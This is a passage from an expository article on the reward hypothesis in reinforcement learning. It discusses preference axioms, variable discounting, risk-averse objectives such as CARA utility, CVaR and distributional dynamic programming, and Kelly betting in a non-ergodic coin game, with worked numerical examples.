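Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had derived almost the same equation a year earlier from an axiom that is easier to grasp. Memorylessness requires that the past never changes the ranking of possible futures. Together with the first four axioms, it implies that every step has a reward and a positive multiplier, which may be above 1, on the value of whatever follows. For example, a fault that halves the value of all later deliveries leaves their ranking unchanged, so memorylessness permits it, with a multiplier of ½.

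Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get a plain sum of rewards, where every multiplier is 1. Under additivity, the earlier steps in one branch of a lottery can be changed without affecting the comparison, even if the other branches differ. Each part of a run can therefore be optimised separately. Memorylessness amounts to Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom without the upper limit of 1 on γ(t), and additivity amounts to the same axiom with γ(t) = 1 throughout.

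The multipliers can express an attitude to risk. Suppose the designer has CARA utility 1 − exp(−aX) for the total number of coins X, and step t earns x coins. Then

u(t·h) = [1 − exp(−ax)] + exp(−ax) · u(h)

which has the required form, with the bracket as the reward and exp(−ax) as the discount. For a = 0.01, an agent that collects 40 coins in two lots of 20 gets a reward of 0.181 and then another 0.181 multiplied by 0.819, or 0.330 in total. An even chance of 100 coins in one step averages 0.316. The agent therefore takes the sure 40, although all it does is maximise an expected return, and its discount has nothing to do with impatience. With one fixed discount this fails as soon as different steps earn different amounts, an obstacle that a theorem of Skalse and Abate generalises. A penalty on the variance of the return doesn't fit either, and Bowling and colleagues trace its failure to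 the fifth axiom.

Silviu Pitis had made the case for variable discounts before either paper. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that walks forever beside a cliff, on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but never climb. Staying forever on the high path is worth 50, on the middle path 0 and on the low path 100. Jumping takes some of the value away:

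| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| From the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 |
| Stay high for one step, then jump down twice | 60 |
| From the middle path, jump down at once | 80 |
| Stay in the middle for one step, then jump | 70 |

No fixed discount can produce these numbers. With γ = 0.9, a step on the high path must have a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, and a step on the middle path must have 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Staying high forever is then worth −30 and staying in the middle −20, so both the order and the amounts are wrong. Any other fixed discount below 1 also makes staying high exactly 10 worse than staying in the middle. The numbers are possible if the discount can vary. For example, a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 on the high path give 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 for the delayed jump and 50 for staying forever.

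Pitis derives the variable discount by adding three axioms to the usual four. Under the first, plans that differ only in situations that cannot arise are equally good. Under the second, a plan the agent prefers before its first action is still the better one afterwards. Under the third, what happens far enough in the future makes hardly any difference. The axioms allow a discount above 1 at some steps, provided that the weight given to the future shrinks in the long run.

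Any fixed discount below 1 is enough if only the best plan matters, since Pitis proves that some reward function then makes the right policy optimal and gives it the right value. But the ranking of inferior plans can still be backwards, as it is on the cliff, and an agent that is still learning, or never finds the best policy, has to choose among those plans. Most practical work keeps the fixed discount anyway, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) narrows the fifth axiom to the fixed-discount case.

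### What the designer still has to get right

If a designer's preferences satisfy all five axioms and the rewards come from those preferences, reward is a utility and maximising expected return is correct by construction.

None of this is evidence that a reward somebody has written down, such as a game score, is that utility. An agent that maximises expected coins, with one unit of reward per coin and no discounting, also satisfies all five axioms, but it chooses differently from a designer who needs a 70 per cent chance of 100 coins before giving up 40. Because the agent's choices are consistent, one can only find the mistake by comparing the gambles it takes with those the designer would accept.

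Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm for working out the rewards from preferences. It sorts the possible steps, together with each step taken twice in a row, and then searches for break-even probabilities. The repeated steps are used to calculate the discount. If a step is worth 5 once and 9.5 twice, γ must be 0.9. This is feasible for a small task, but the list contains every possible observation paired with every action, so for a robot with a camera it would be too long to work through. Designers mostly choose rewards by judgement instead, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that those rewards match the preferences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention another way to make the hypothesis true: give a reward of +1 whenever the agent does what a desired policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. That requires knowing the right behaviour beforehand, including which gambles to take.

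The preferences in the theorem can belong to the agent or to its designer. Bowling and colleagues begin with subjective goals, where the agent itself has the preferences and can compute the reward from its own observations. More often a designer has a goal for a separate agent, which they call an objective goal. The histories then consist of what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes. If the drinks robot has no sensor on its tray but the designer can see the tray, the designer can still give a reward of 4 for milk after coffee and 0 for milk alone. The designer applies any discounts before sending the rewards, so the agent only has to add them up. The five axioms now apply to the designer's preferences, and the attitude to risk in the rewards is also the designer's, so the agent need not have one of its own.

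### Do people's goals satisfy the axioms?

Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others have documented many ways in which people's choices violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it, and that their theorem is about goals that can be stated rationally. This reply is reasonable when people regard their choice as a mistake once the violation is explained to them, but weaker when they still stand by the choice.

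The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain 1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of 5 million to an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. With u(0) = 0, the first preference implies 0.11 · u(1m) > 0.10 · u(5m), and the second implies the opposite. No utility function, however concave, fits both preferences, so no reward does either.

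Independence rules out attitudes to risk like those in Allais's case, where the value of one branch of a gamble depends on what the other branches contain. It allows risk aversion about money, since an agent with a concave utility of money is risk-averse and still satisfies the axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) uses Allais's case to argue that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives, which is too strong if taken literally.

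Abel and his colleagues' objection to completeness seems stronger when measured against actual goals. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length. The same may be true of happiness and justice, or of a walk on the beach and breakfast, yet a reward function puts all of them on one scale. Abel also co-wrote *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, and he and his colleagues do not conclude that the hypothesis should be abandoned. They ask researchers to notice what they give up when they write down a reward, and to stay open to other ways of describing goals. Alternatives already exist, such as the version of utility theory without completeness that Robert Aumann worked out in 1962.

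### Several goals at once

A self-driving taxi should be safe, punctual and economical, which are hard to put on one scale. A common approach is to maximise one quantity subject to limits on the averages of the others. Suppose a robot collecting cans must keep its chance of needing a rescue at 10 per cent or less. A fast route collects 10 cans with a 20 per cent chance of a rescue, and a slow route collects 4 with none. The fast route breaks the limit, so the slow route is better. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot goes out at all. The fast route's overall chance of a rescue falls to 10 per cent, which is within the limit, and it collects more cans on average, so it is now better. Adding the coin flip has reversed the preference between the routes, which violates the independence axiom.

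Bowling and colleagues accept that such goals have no Markov reward, but they think the goals are at fault. Once the coin has sent the robot out, the robot takes a 20 per cent risk merely because it might have stayed at home. They find it hard to see why something that could have happened but didn't should affect what is best now.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) instead keeps independence and gives up continuity, building on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner. Without continuity, utilities become lists of numbers compared entry by entry, with later entries used only to break ties. Under the paper's "Safety First" axiom, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. The agent then ranks lotteries by their probability of safety, and by expected reward only when those probabilities are equal.

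A single number can't reproduce this. If an accident carries a penalty of a million points, an agent will still give up a safe 40 points for a risky 50 whenever the chance of an accident is below about one in 100,000. Raising the penalty lowers that threshold but never removes it. Under a condition much like a discount below 1, these goals always have a best policy that doesn't randomise, whereas goals with limits on averages may require an agent to randomise.

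The drawback is that the second number matters only when the first is exactly tied. Almost everything a real robot does slightly changes its chance of an accident, so it might hardly ever do its work. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals which permit no trade-off may be uncommon. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating objectives and found none that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

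### Later objections and extensions

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, use biology to argue against two of the axioms. Evolution produces organisms in separate niches that nobody can rank as better or worse, which they see as a failure of completeness. They also argue that bodily needs break independence because they are limits to respect rather than quantities to maximise. They don't dispute the theorem. But dying of thirst happens within a particular history, so a utility function can give that history a very low value. Only a limit on averages across many possible lives, like the robot's limit on rescues, breaks independence.

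*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes the more practical complaint that nobody knows how to break reward maximisation into manageable parts for a problem as large as a Zelda video game, and therefore proposes eliminating the reward function. This complaint is about the difficulty of finding a good policy, and a goal can have a good reward even if no current algorithm can maximise it.

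Some widely used algorithms don't maximise expected return even when the reward is a utility, because they add a bonus for keeping the choice of action random. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that this bonus is incompatible with the usual form of the independence axiom. Under that axiom, a lottery between two actions each worth 10 should also be worth 10, but with a bonus of standard size the agent values the choice between them at 10 + ln 2, or about 10.69. Pitis reconciles the two by applying independence only to chance events in the environment, so that the extra 0.69 is the value of being able to choose. He derives the exact bonus from further axioms, one of which he calls a strong assumption, and warns that they suit actions that are really distinct. Adding a copy of one of the two actions would raise the value to about 11.10.

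The bonus can make an agent seem cautious when it is not responding to risk. Under Pitis's rule, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. With rewards in coins and β = 0.1, the agent chooses a sure 40 over an even chance of 100 or nothing about 27 per cent of the time. It chooses 40 over a sure 50 equally often, because both alternatives have a value of 50.

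## Being risk-averse about the total reward

Suppose that reward counts coins, and a designer wants the agent to be risk-averse about how many coins it has at the end of a run. If the task has a single payment, the designer can apply a concave function, such as the square root, to that payment and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. In a task with several payments, this method makes the agent add up the square roots of the individual payments, which is not the same as taking the square root of the total.

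### Bending each payment

If each payment is scored by its square root, four payments of 1 coin score 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, while one payment of 4 coins scores 2. Both options are certain and total 4 coins. An agent that maximises the sum of square roots would even choose the four single coins over one certain payment of 15, which scores 3.87, giving up 11 coins without avoiding any risk.

The agent's choices between gambles also depend on how the coins arrive. Suppose it can take a sure 40 coins or a half chance of 100. The sure 40 has a score of √40 = 6.32 and the gamble has an average score of ½ · √100 = 5, so the agent takes the sure 40. If the 100 coins instead arrive in four lots of 25, a win has a score of 4 × √25 = 20 and the gamble's average rises to 10. The agent now gambles, although the possible totals are the same.

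Taking the square root of each payment also ignores how the risks at different steps combine. Suppose two steps each pay 4 coins or nothing with equal probability. If one coin toss settles both steps, the agent ends with 8 coins or nothing. If each step has its own toss, the chance of ending with nothing falls from a half to a quarter. The sum of the square roots averages 2 in both cases, so an agent that maximizes it is indifferent between them. The square root of the total averages 1.41 with one toss and 1.71 with two, so an agent that maximizes it prefers two tosses, as would a designer who is risk-averse about the total.

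In some tasks, it is right to apply a concave utility function to each payment and maximise the sum. If each payment has to be used up before the next arrives, as with meals, four small payments are better than one large payment with the same total. This reasoning doesn't apply to money that the agent can save.

Chen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *MARS-DA*, bend the reward step by step for a program that sells electricity. It runs a simulated 100-megawatt gas plant on historical prices from PJM Interconnection, an American grid operator. For each hour the program decides how much capacity to sell a day ahead and how much to leave for the real-time market, where prices are more volatile. Two sub-agents specialise in one market each, and a manager learns how to blend their proposals. If the plant's profit in an hour is π, the manager's reward is

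π/1000 − (5/2) · (π/100)²

The squared term is meant to discourage what Chen and colleagues call "jackpot-seeking", but it also makes the reward fall once profit is high enough. With these constants and profit in dollars, the reward peaks at a profit of 2 dollars an hour, and a profit of 1,000 dollars gives a reward of −249. Presumably the program measures profit in some other unit, but anyone who uses a quadratic has to check that ordinary profits stay below the peak.

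On 2022 prices the system earned 60.1 million dollars, less than the 67.6 million earned by a single agent trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. But its profits were steadier, with a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 0.978 against 0.545. On prices from 2024 and 2025 it earned 4.45 million against the single agent's 1.46 million. It is hard to know how much of this is due to the bent reward, because Chen and colleagues tested versions with fixed blending and with a third sub-agent, but none in which the manager simply maximised profit. A penalty on each hour's profit also does not depend on whether bad hours come together, which matters for the year's total if a mild spell depresses prices for a week.

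### Why no reward reproduces a bent total

The designer might hope to find a cleverer reward, one whose ordinary return equals the square root of the total number of coins. Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible under fairly general conditions. Take two Markov rewards with the same discount factor γ, where γ is at least 0.5, and let G₁ and G₂ be their returns. If G₁ and G₂ put all conceivable runs in the same order, then

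G₂ = b · G₁ + c

for some positive b and some constant c. One return is only a shifted and stretched copy of the other, so the two rewards lead to the same choices between gambles.

No Markov reward can produce any of the usual risk-averse utilities of the return (exponential, power, logarithmic, and quadratic up to its peak). Each of them rises with the return, so it ranks runs in the same order as the return does. By the theorem, a Markov reward that preserves this order must produce a straight-line function of the return, and these utilities are all curved.

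An example with γ = 0.5 shows where the obstacle comes from. Suppose a step can pay 0, 40 or 100. A run that pays 40 at once and nothing afterwards has a return of 40. So does a run that pays 100 on steps 3 and 4, again on steps 7 and 8, and so on every fourth step, because

25 + 12.5 + 1.5625 + 0.78125 + … = 40

Any new reward that ranks runs the same way must give these two runs the same value. If it keeps 0 at 0 and turns 100 into 10, the second run is worth 4, so it must also turn 40 into 4, not the 6.32 that the square root would give.

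If γ is at least 0.5, the same comparison fixes every reward between the smallest and the largest, because some stream of only those two rewards always has the required value. This fails with γ = 0.4. A payment of 100 on every step from the second onwards is worth only 66.7, and any stream that pays 100 on the first step is worth at least 100, so no stream of 0s and 100s is worth exactly 80. Skalse and Abate leave open whether their theorem extends to such low discount factors, and point out that in practice γ is usually 0.9 or more.

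A more important limit is that the theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that cannot happen in a given environment. In a real task, a run with a reward of 100 on exactly those steps may be impossible, and then the new reward need not preserve the comparison. Skalse and Abate give the example of a tree-shaped environment, where each path leads to its own end point. The designer can attach any number to each end point, so the rewards can express any transformation of the return. A single choice between 40 and a gamble is a very small tree, which is why a logarithmic reward worked for it.

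Skalse and Abate find this workaround unconvincing. The designer would have to know the environment in detail, whereas reinforcement learning is supposed to work in unknown environments, and the same reward could produce different behaviour in a different environment. These objections seem right for a robot in a building, but less so for a board game whose rules the designer knows.

### What the agent has to remember

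Caution about a total can make the best action depend on what the agent has already earned. Suppose the designer's utility is the square root of the final total, and the agent meets the 40-or-100 gamble as its last choice, with w coins in hand. The sure 40 is better when

√(w + 40) > ½√(w + 100) + ½√w

which works out as w < 22.5. An agent with 10 coins should take the sure amount and one with 30 should gamble. If the agent's state doesn't include the number of coins, its policy cannot tell these cases apart. Under a Markov reward and the standard goal, such a policy is always good enough, because at least one best policy depends on the current state alone.

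Bowling and colleagues make the point with a smaller task. Chance first gives the agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then picks a second reward of 0 or 1 for itself. The goal is the mean total minus a penalty times the variance of the total. With equal odds and a penalty of 3, the four plans without further randomness come out as follows:

| Plan for the second reward | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Mean − 3 × variance |
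|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always pick 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Repeat the first reward | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Pick the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a penalty of k, always picking 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25k and picking the opposite of the first reward scores 1, so picking the opposite is best when k is above 2. The agent must remember the first reward to do this. If the second step looks the same to the agent whatever the first reward was, no Markov reward makes this the best behaviour under the standard goal.

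But the plan is itself odd. After chance has given the agent a 1, it turns down a free 1 just to make its total match the total in a case that didn't happen. With a penalty of 3, it would also prefer a certain 0 to an even chance of 0 or 1, because the gamble scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. No utility function that rises with the total leads to such choices. A variance penalty therefore violates the independence axiom as well as Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, so a designer who wants caution has reason to avoid the penalty.

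As with the drinks robot, the designer can fix this by adding the missing information to the state, in this case the running total. A Markov reward can then favour picking 1 when the total is 0 and picking 0 when the total is 1.

With the running total in the state, the designer can also apply the subtraction that Bowling and colleagues used for whole histories, and the agent has to remember only one extra number. For any finite utility function f of the final total, the reward after each step is

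f(new total) − f(old total)

If each reward is the increase in the square root of the total coins received, four payments of 1 coin give rewards of 1, 0.414, 0.318 and 0.268. These add up to 2, the same as the reward for one payment of 4 coins.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* extends the construction to discounted tasks. The running total, which the paper calls stock, is divided by γ at every step to keep past rewards in the same units as current ones. The extension works only if multiplying the total by γ multiplies the utility, measured from its value at zero, by a fixed factor. For the square root that factor is √γ, because √(γx) = √γ · √x, but an exponential utility has no such factor.

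*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* also argues that starting from a utility of the total is easier than writing rewards by hand. It cites a 2023 review by Knox and others of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Even under the most risk-averse of these functions, a policy would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the reviewers' estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. Choosing f at least makes the designer state an attitude to risk in the total, although it doesn't help them decide how many coins to deduct for a crash.

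A larger problem is that the repair can multiply the number of states. A task with 50 states and 1,000 possible totals can turn into one with 50,000 states, and the agent has to learn what to do in each.

### Exponential utility needs no running total

Another approach leaves the reward as a count of coins and changes how the algorithm uses it. Ronald Howard and James Matheson showed in 1972 how to do this for exponential, or CARA, utility. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) gives Howard and Matheson's equation in modern form.

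Maximising the expected CARA utility of the total means minimising the expected value of exp(−a · total). Split the total into what the agent has already earned and what is still to come:

exp(−a · total) = exp(−a · past) · exp(−a · future)

The factor for the past is the same whatever the agent does next, so it can't affect which action is best. The agent therefore doesn't need to keep track of how much it has earned.

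Now let C(s) be the certainty equivalent of everything still to come from state s. By the definition of a certainty equivalent, the average of exp(−a · future) from state s equals exp(−a · C(s)), so one number can stand for all the later gambles. Working backwards from the end of the task, where C is 0, gives

C(s) = max [ −(1/a) · ln Σ p(s′) · exp(−a · (r + C(s′))) ]

The maximum is over the available actions, the sum is over the states s′ that can follow, p(s′) is the probability of each, and r is the reward for moving to s′. As a shrinks to zero, the bracketed expression approaches the ordinary average of r + C(s′), and the agent becomes risk-neutral about coins.

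For the even chance of 100 or nothing with a = 0.01, the certainty equivalent is

−100 · ln(½ · e⁻¹ + ½ · 1) = −100 · ln 0.684 ≈ 38

The agent takes the sure 40. Suppose a coin toss comes before this choice, and tails ends the run with nothing. The state after heads has a value of 40, so the value of the whole task is −100 · ln(½ · e^(−0.4) + ½) ≈ 18.0, compared with a mean total reward of 20. This calculation used only the value 40 from the later choice.

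The small-risk rule sets the premium at half the coefficient times the variance, which gives nearly the same answer here: 50 − 0.005 × 2,500 = 37.5. Exponential utility therefore acts much like a mild variance penalty, but the utility always rises with the total, so the agent never refuses a free coin.

An agent can also learn these values by trial and error. Marthe and colleagues describe an algorithm by Vivek Borkar that updates its estimates as ordinary methods do, but averages the exponentials of the returns instead of the returns.

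Ignoring past reward has a drawback. If the agent meets the 40-or-100 choice a hundred times in one run, it takes the sure 40 every time and ends with 4,000. Taking every gamble would give 5,000 on average, and fewer than 2 runs in 100 would end below 4,000. Many designers who are cautious about one such gamble would want the agent to take all hundred. With a = 0.01 it never will, because its certainty equivalent for a hundred independent gambles is exactly a hundred times that for one, or about 3,800.

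Discounting causes a different problem. A reward on a later step counts for less in the return, so at step t the agent's effective coefficient of risk aversion has shrunk from a to aγᵗ. With a = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent takes the sure 40 if the choice comes within the first 20 steps and gambles if it comes later, even though the prizes and odds are the same. Marthe and colleagues note that a method Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel published in 1987 can still find the best policy, but the policy then depends on the step number as well as the state.

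### Why the exponential is special

Howard and Matheson's recursion is a form of dynamic programming, which solves a task backwards and keeps the best option in each state as it goes. Marthe and colleagues prove that no similar recursion exists for the square root in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, if the agent does not track its running total. Among objectives that vary continuously with the distribution of the return, including those that aren't expected utilities, dynamic programming can exactly optimise only the mean, the exponential utilities, and any objective that ranks policies in the same way as one of these.

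The proof uses two properties of the backward method. First, the method chooses the best action in each state regardless of what would happen in the other states the agent might have reached by chance. This works only if the objective satisfies the independence axiom, in which case it is an expected utility by the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Second, the method ignores past rewards, so adding the same amount to two gambles must not reverse the agent's preference between them. The only increasing, continuous utility functions with that property are linear and exponential.

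The result holds even for distributional reinforcement learning, in which algorithms store the whole distribution of the return in each state and not only its mean. These algorithms do help to assess a given policy. One can compute the variance of its return exactly with simple recursions, and estimate many other properties from the stored distributions. Finding the policy with the best value of such a property is harder, because the best action in one state may depend on the rest of the run.

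Some researchers use other risk measures in the step-by-step updates anyway. Marthe and colleagues' theorem implies that these algorithms cannot guarantee the best policy by the chosen measure. They report that such algorithms sometimes reach a higher average return, or reach it faster, and suggest that the altered updates change how the agent explores.

### Judging a policy by its worst outcomes

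Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a popular measure of this kind, comes from finance. The designer chooses a fraction τ, and the CVaR of a policy is its average return over the worst τ of its outcomes. This is the ordinary mean if τ is 1, and the mean of the worst tenth of outcomes if τ is 0.1.

For an even chance of 100 or nothing, the worst half of the outcomes are all 0, so the CVaR is 0 when τ is a half or less. At τ = 0.8, the worst 80 per cent consists of the 50 per cent chance of nothing and another 30 per cent from the wins, which gives

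(0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 100) / 0.8 = 37.5

The agent takes the sure 40 whenever τ is below five-sixths. Unlike the coefficient a in exponential utility, τ does not depend on the unit of reward. But if τ is one-half or less, the agent would also take the sure 40 over an even chance of nothing or a million.

CVaR violates the independence axiom. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* gives an example with τ = ½. A sure 0 has a CVaR of 0, and an even chance of −1 or 2 has a CVaR of −1, so the sure 0 is better. Suppose a fair coin now decides whether the agent receives a sure 2 or faces that choice. If it plans to take the sure 0, the worst half of its outcomes are all 0. If it plans to gamble, it ends with −1 a quarter of the time and with 2 otherwise. The worst half then contains equal shares of −1 and 2, which average 0.5, so the agent plans to gamble.

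If the coin then sends the agent to the choice, and the agent recalculates the CVaR from there, it prefers the sure 0 again. An algorithm that settles the last choice first, as dynamic programming does, would pick the sure 0 and miss the better plan.

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott found a way round this in 2011, which relies on another formula for the same quantity. Choose a target g and subtract the average shortfall below it, weighted by 1/τ. The CVaR is the highest value that any target gives:

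CVaR = max over g of [ g − (1/τ) · E(shortfall below g) ]

In the 40-or-100 gamble with τ = 0.8, the best target is 100. The average shortfall is 50, so the formula gives 100 − 50/0.8 = 37.5, as before.

For a fixed target, the agent minimises its expected shortfall. This is the same as maximising an ordinary expected utility of the total, in which each coin up to the target is worth the same and coins beyond it are worth nothing. The state has to include the running total so that the agent knows how far it still is from the target. In the coin-toss example, the best plan has a target of 2. Once the toss has led the agent to the choice, the sure 0 falls short by 2, while the gamble falls short by 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. An agent that keeps its target of 2 therefore sticks to its plan and gambles. The designer repeats the calculation for a range of targets and keeps the best one.

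### Combining the running total with the full distribution

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* presents a method that stores the full distribution of the return and includes the running total in the state. In tasks with a limited number of steps and no discounting, this method can optimise any expected utility of the total. It can also optimise CVaR using the search for a target.

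In discounted tasks that may never end, the guarantees cover fewer utilities. The utility function must satisfy the scaling condition described above, and its slope must have an upper limit. Expected shortfall meets both conditions, but the square root is excluded because its slope becomes infinite at zero. Whether the limit on the slope is necessary is an open question, but the paper gives an example where the method fails for a utility that jumps from 0 to 1.

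An ordinary algorithm can optimise nearly all the same expected utilities without storing the distribution, if the reward is f(new total) − f(old total) or its discounted version. Storing the distribution matters for a few rules that are not expected utilities. Under one such rule, a policy is acceptable if its total is certain not to be negative, and all other policies are equally bad. In tasks with limited steps and no discounting, the method in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* can optimise this rule, and the paper proves that no reward reproduces it, even when the state includes the running total.

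A practical advantage is that one trained agent can aim for many different returns. In the paper's experiments, neural network agents could collect positive and negative rewards in different corners of small grid worlds. With γ = 0.997, agents given target discounted returns of 7, 5 and 3 achieved 6.95, 4.98 and 3.00 on average, without retraining.

In another of these grids, the researchers trained agents to maximise CVaR. One corner gave a reward of 1 and ended the run. The opposite corner gave 3, but the agent first had to cross a cell that gave −2 half the time. At low values of τ the agents went to the safe corner, and at higher values they chose the risky one more often, as the theory predicts.

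However, the grid is a strange test of caution. Without discounting, the risky corner gives a total reward of 3 or 1, so it is never worse than the safe one. With discounting, its worst return is 0.988, compared with 0.994 for the safe corner, only because the negative reward comes a step before the positive one and is discounted less. For any τ up to a half, maximizing CVaR means giving up an average gain of almost 1 to avoid a loss of 0.006, which few designers would want.

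Some runs in this grid also ended with a return of zero, which is a bad result at any τ. The researchers attribute this to errors in the learned distributions. If the agent starts with a target so low that every action seems certain to meet it, all actions look equally good and it moves at random. Meanwhile, at every step, the 1/γ factor raises the return it still needs, until it can no longer meet the target.

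## Betting a share of one's wealth over and over

When an agent repeatedly bets a share of its wealth, each result changes the size of all its later wins and losses. The bets that give the highest average wealth can then leave almost every agent poor, even if each bet is favourable.

### A favourable coin that ruins most players

Suppose a player starts with 100 coins. In each round, a fair coin toss either raises the amount staked by 50 per cent or cuts it by 40 per cent. A player who stakes everything every round has either 150 or 60 coins after the first round, an average of 105. Expected wealth grows by 5 per cent per round, to 100 × 1.05ⁿ after n rounds.

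However, one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After two rounds the equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36 coins. They average 110.25, but three of the four are losses. Over many rounds heads and tails come up about equally often, so a typical player loses roughly 5 per cent of their wealth per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

A player needs at least 558 heads to be ahead after 1,000 rounds, and only about one player in 7,000 gets that many. The median player ends with about 10⁻²¹ coins, while expected wealth is about 10²³. Nearly all of that expectation comes from runs with around 714 heads, and the chance of getting at least 700 is about 1 in 10³⁷.

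A quantity is ergodic if its average over many runs at one moment equals its average along a single very long run. The change in wealth per round is not ergodic in this game, because its average over many runs keeps growing while its average along almost every single run tends to zero.

### The stake that makes wealth grow fastest

The player can do better by staking only a share F of their wealth in each round. A head then multiplies total wealth by 1 + 0.5F and a tail by 1 − 0.4F, so a head and a tail together give

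(1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) = 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²

Typical growth is highest where 0.1 − 0.4F = 0, at F = 0.25. Wealth then typically grows by about 0.62 per cent per round (a factor of √1.0125). At F = 0.5 typical growth is zero, and at higher stakes wealth typically shrinks.

The Kelly criterion, published by John Kelly in 1956, is the rule of choosing the stake with the highest long-run growth. This is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, because the logarithm of final wealth is the logarithm of starting wealth plus one term per round, and by the law of large numbers the average of those terms approaches its expected value. Kelly's player therefore acts like Bernoulli's, although Bernoulli started from an assumption about what money is worth to its owner.

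Other utility functions lead to other stakes. For the four in this table, the best share is the same at every level of wealth and however many rounds remain:

| Utility of final wealth w | Best stake | Growth of expected wealth per round | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | everything | 5% | −5.1% |
| √w | 50% | 2.5% | 0% |
| ln w | 25% | 1.25% | 0.62% |
| −1/w | about 12.5% | 0.62% | 0.47% |

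A player with Cramer's square-root utility stakes half their wealth each round, which typically doesn't grow it but gives a small chance of a large fortune. A player with utility −1/w accepts slower growth than Kelly's player in exchange for smaller swings. An agent with CARA utility stakes a fixed number of coins per round instead of a share, about 0.25/a for a coefficient a, so it stakes a smaller share of its wealth as it grows richer.

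### Training agents on wealth and on its logarithm

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, tested what a standard algorithm learns from this game. The agent starts with 100 coins and chooses F in each round. At first they set the reward equal to the change in wealth. They trained a policy with PPO for 100,000 episodes, using the default settings of a standard implementation, and then ran it 100 times for 1,000 rounds each.

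All ten plotted runs ended below 100 coins. Across all 100 runs, the agents ended with a mean of 115 coins but a median of 0.00025, so at least half of them lost almost everything.

They then trained PPO again with the change in the logarithm of wealth as the reward. This time all ten plotted runs ended well ahead. Over all 100 runs, the median final wealth was 5,645 coins and the mean was 15,883.

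The agents trained on wealth also had the lower mean, which is surprising because their training was supposed to maximise the mean. Baumann and colleagues explain that a few of the 100,000 training episodes produced huge wins, which made risky stakes look valuable, but 100 test runs were too few to include such wins. When they ran the same policy a million times, its mean rose to about 48,010, above the mean of the agents trained on the logarithm. Even with a mean that high, nearly every run could have ended in ruin. If one run in a million ended with 48 billion coins and the rest with nothing, the mean would be 48,000.

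Neither policy came close to the best one for its reward. A constant stake of a quarter, the Kelly stake, would give a median of about 49,800 coins and an expected wealth of about 24.8 million, far more than either policy achieved on either measure. The agents trained on the logarithm did roughly as well as a constant stake of a tenth would. Baumann and colleagues also report that training on the logarithm sometimes gets stuck at a stake of zero. Although PPO did not find the Kelly stake, the experiment is good evidence that the choice of reward can determine whether most agents are ruined.

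The logarithmic reward is f(new total) − f(old total) from the previous section, with the logarithm as f. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the logarithm of final wealth minus the logarithm of starting wealth. Starting wealth is fixed, so maximising the expected return is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of final wealth. The reward is Markov as long as the state includes wealth. In the coin game the agent doesn't need to know its wealth, since the reward is ln(1 + 0.5F) after a head and ln(1 − 0.4F) after a tail. It would need to know its wealth if it chose its stakes as a number of coins or also earned a fixed wage.

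With a discount factor, the rewards no longer add up to final log wealth, because early growth counts for more. The best stake in this game is still a quarter, since each round's reward depends only on that round's stake. Discounting also doesn't fix the problem with training an agent on wealth. With γ = 0.99, staking everything makes the expected reward grow by 5 per cent a round while the discount reduces it by only 1 per cent, so in an endless game the expected return is infinite, as in the St Petersburg game.

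### Learning the curve from data

A designer who knows the rules of the coin game can work out that the logarithm is the right transformation for long-run growth. Baumann and colleagues also propose a way to estimate a transformation when the rules are unknown. They record one run and measure how the squared change in wealth depends on the current level u. If v(u) is a smooth curve fitted to those squared changes, the transformation is

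h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u)

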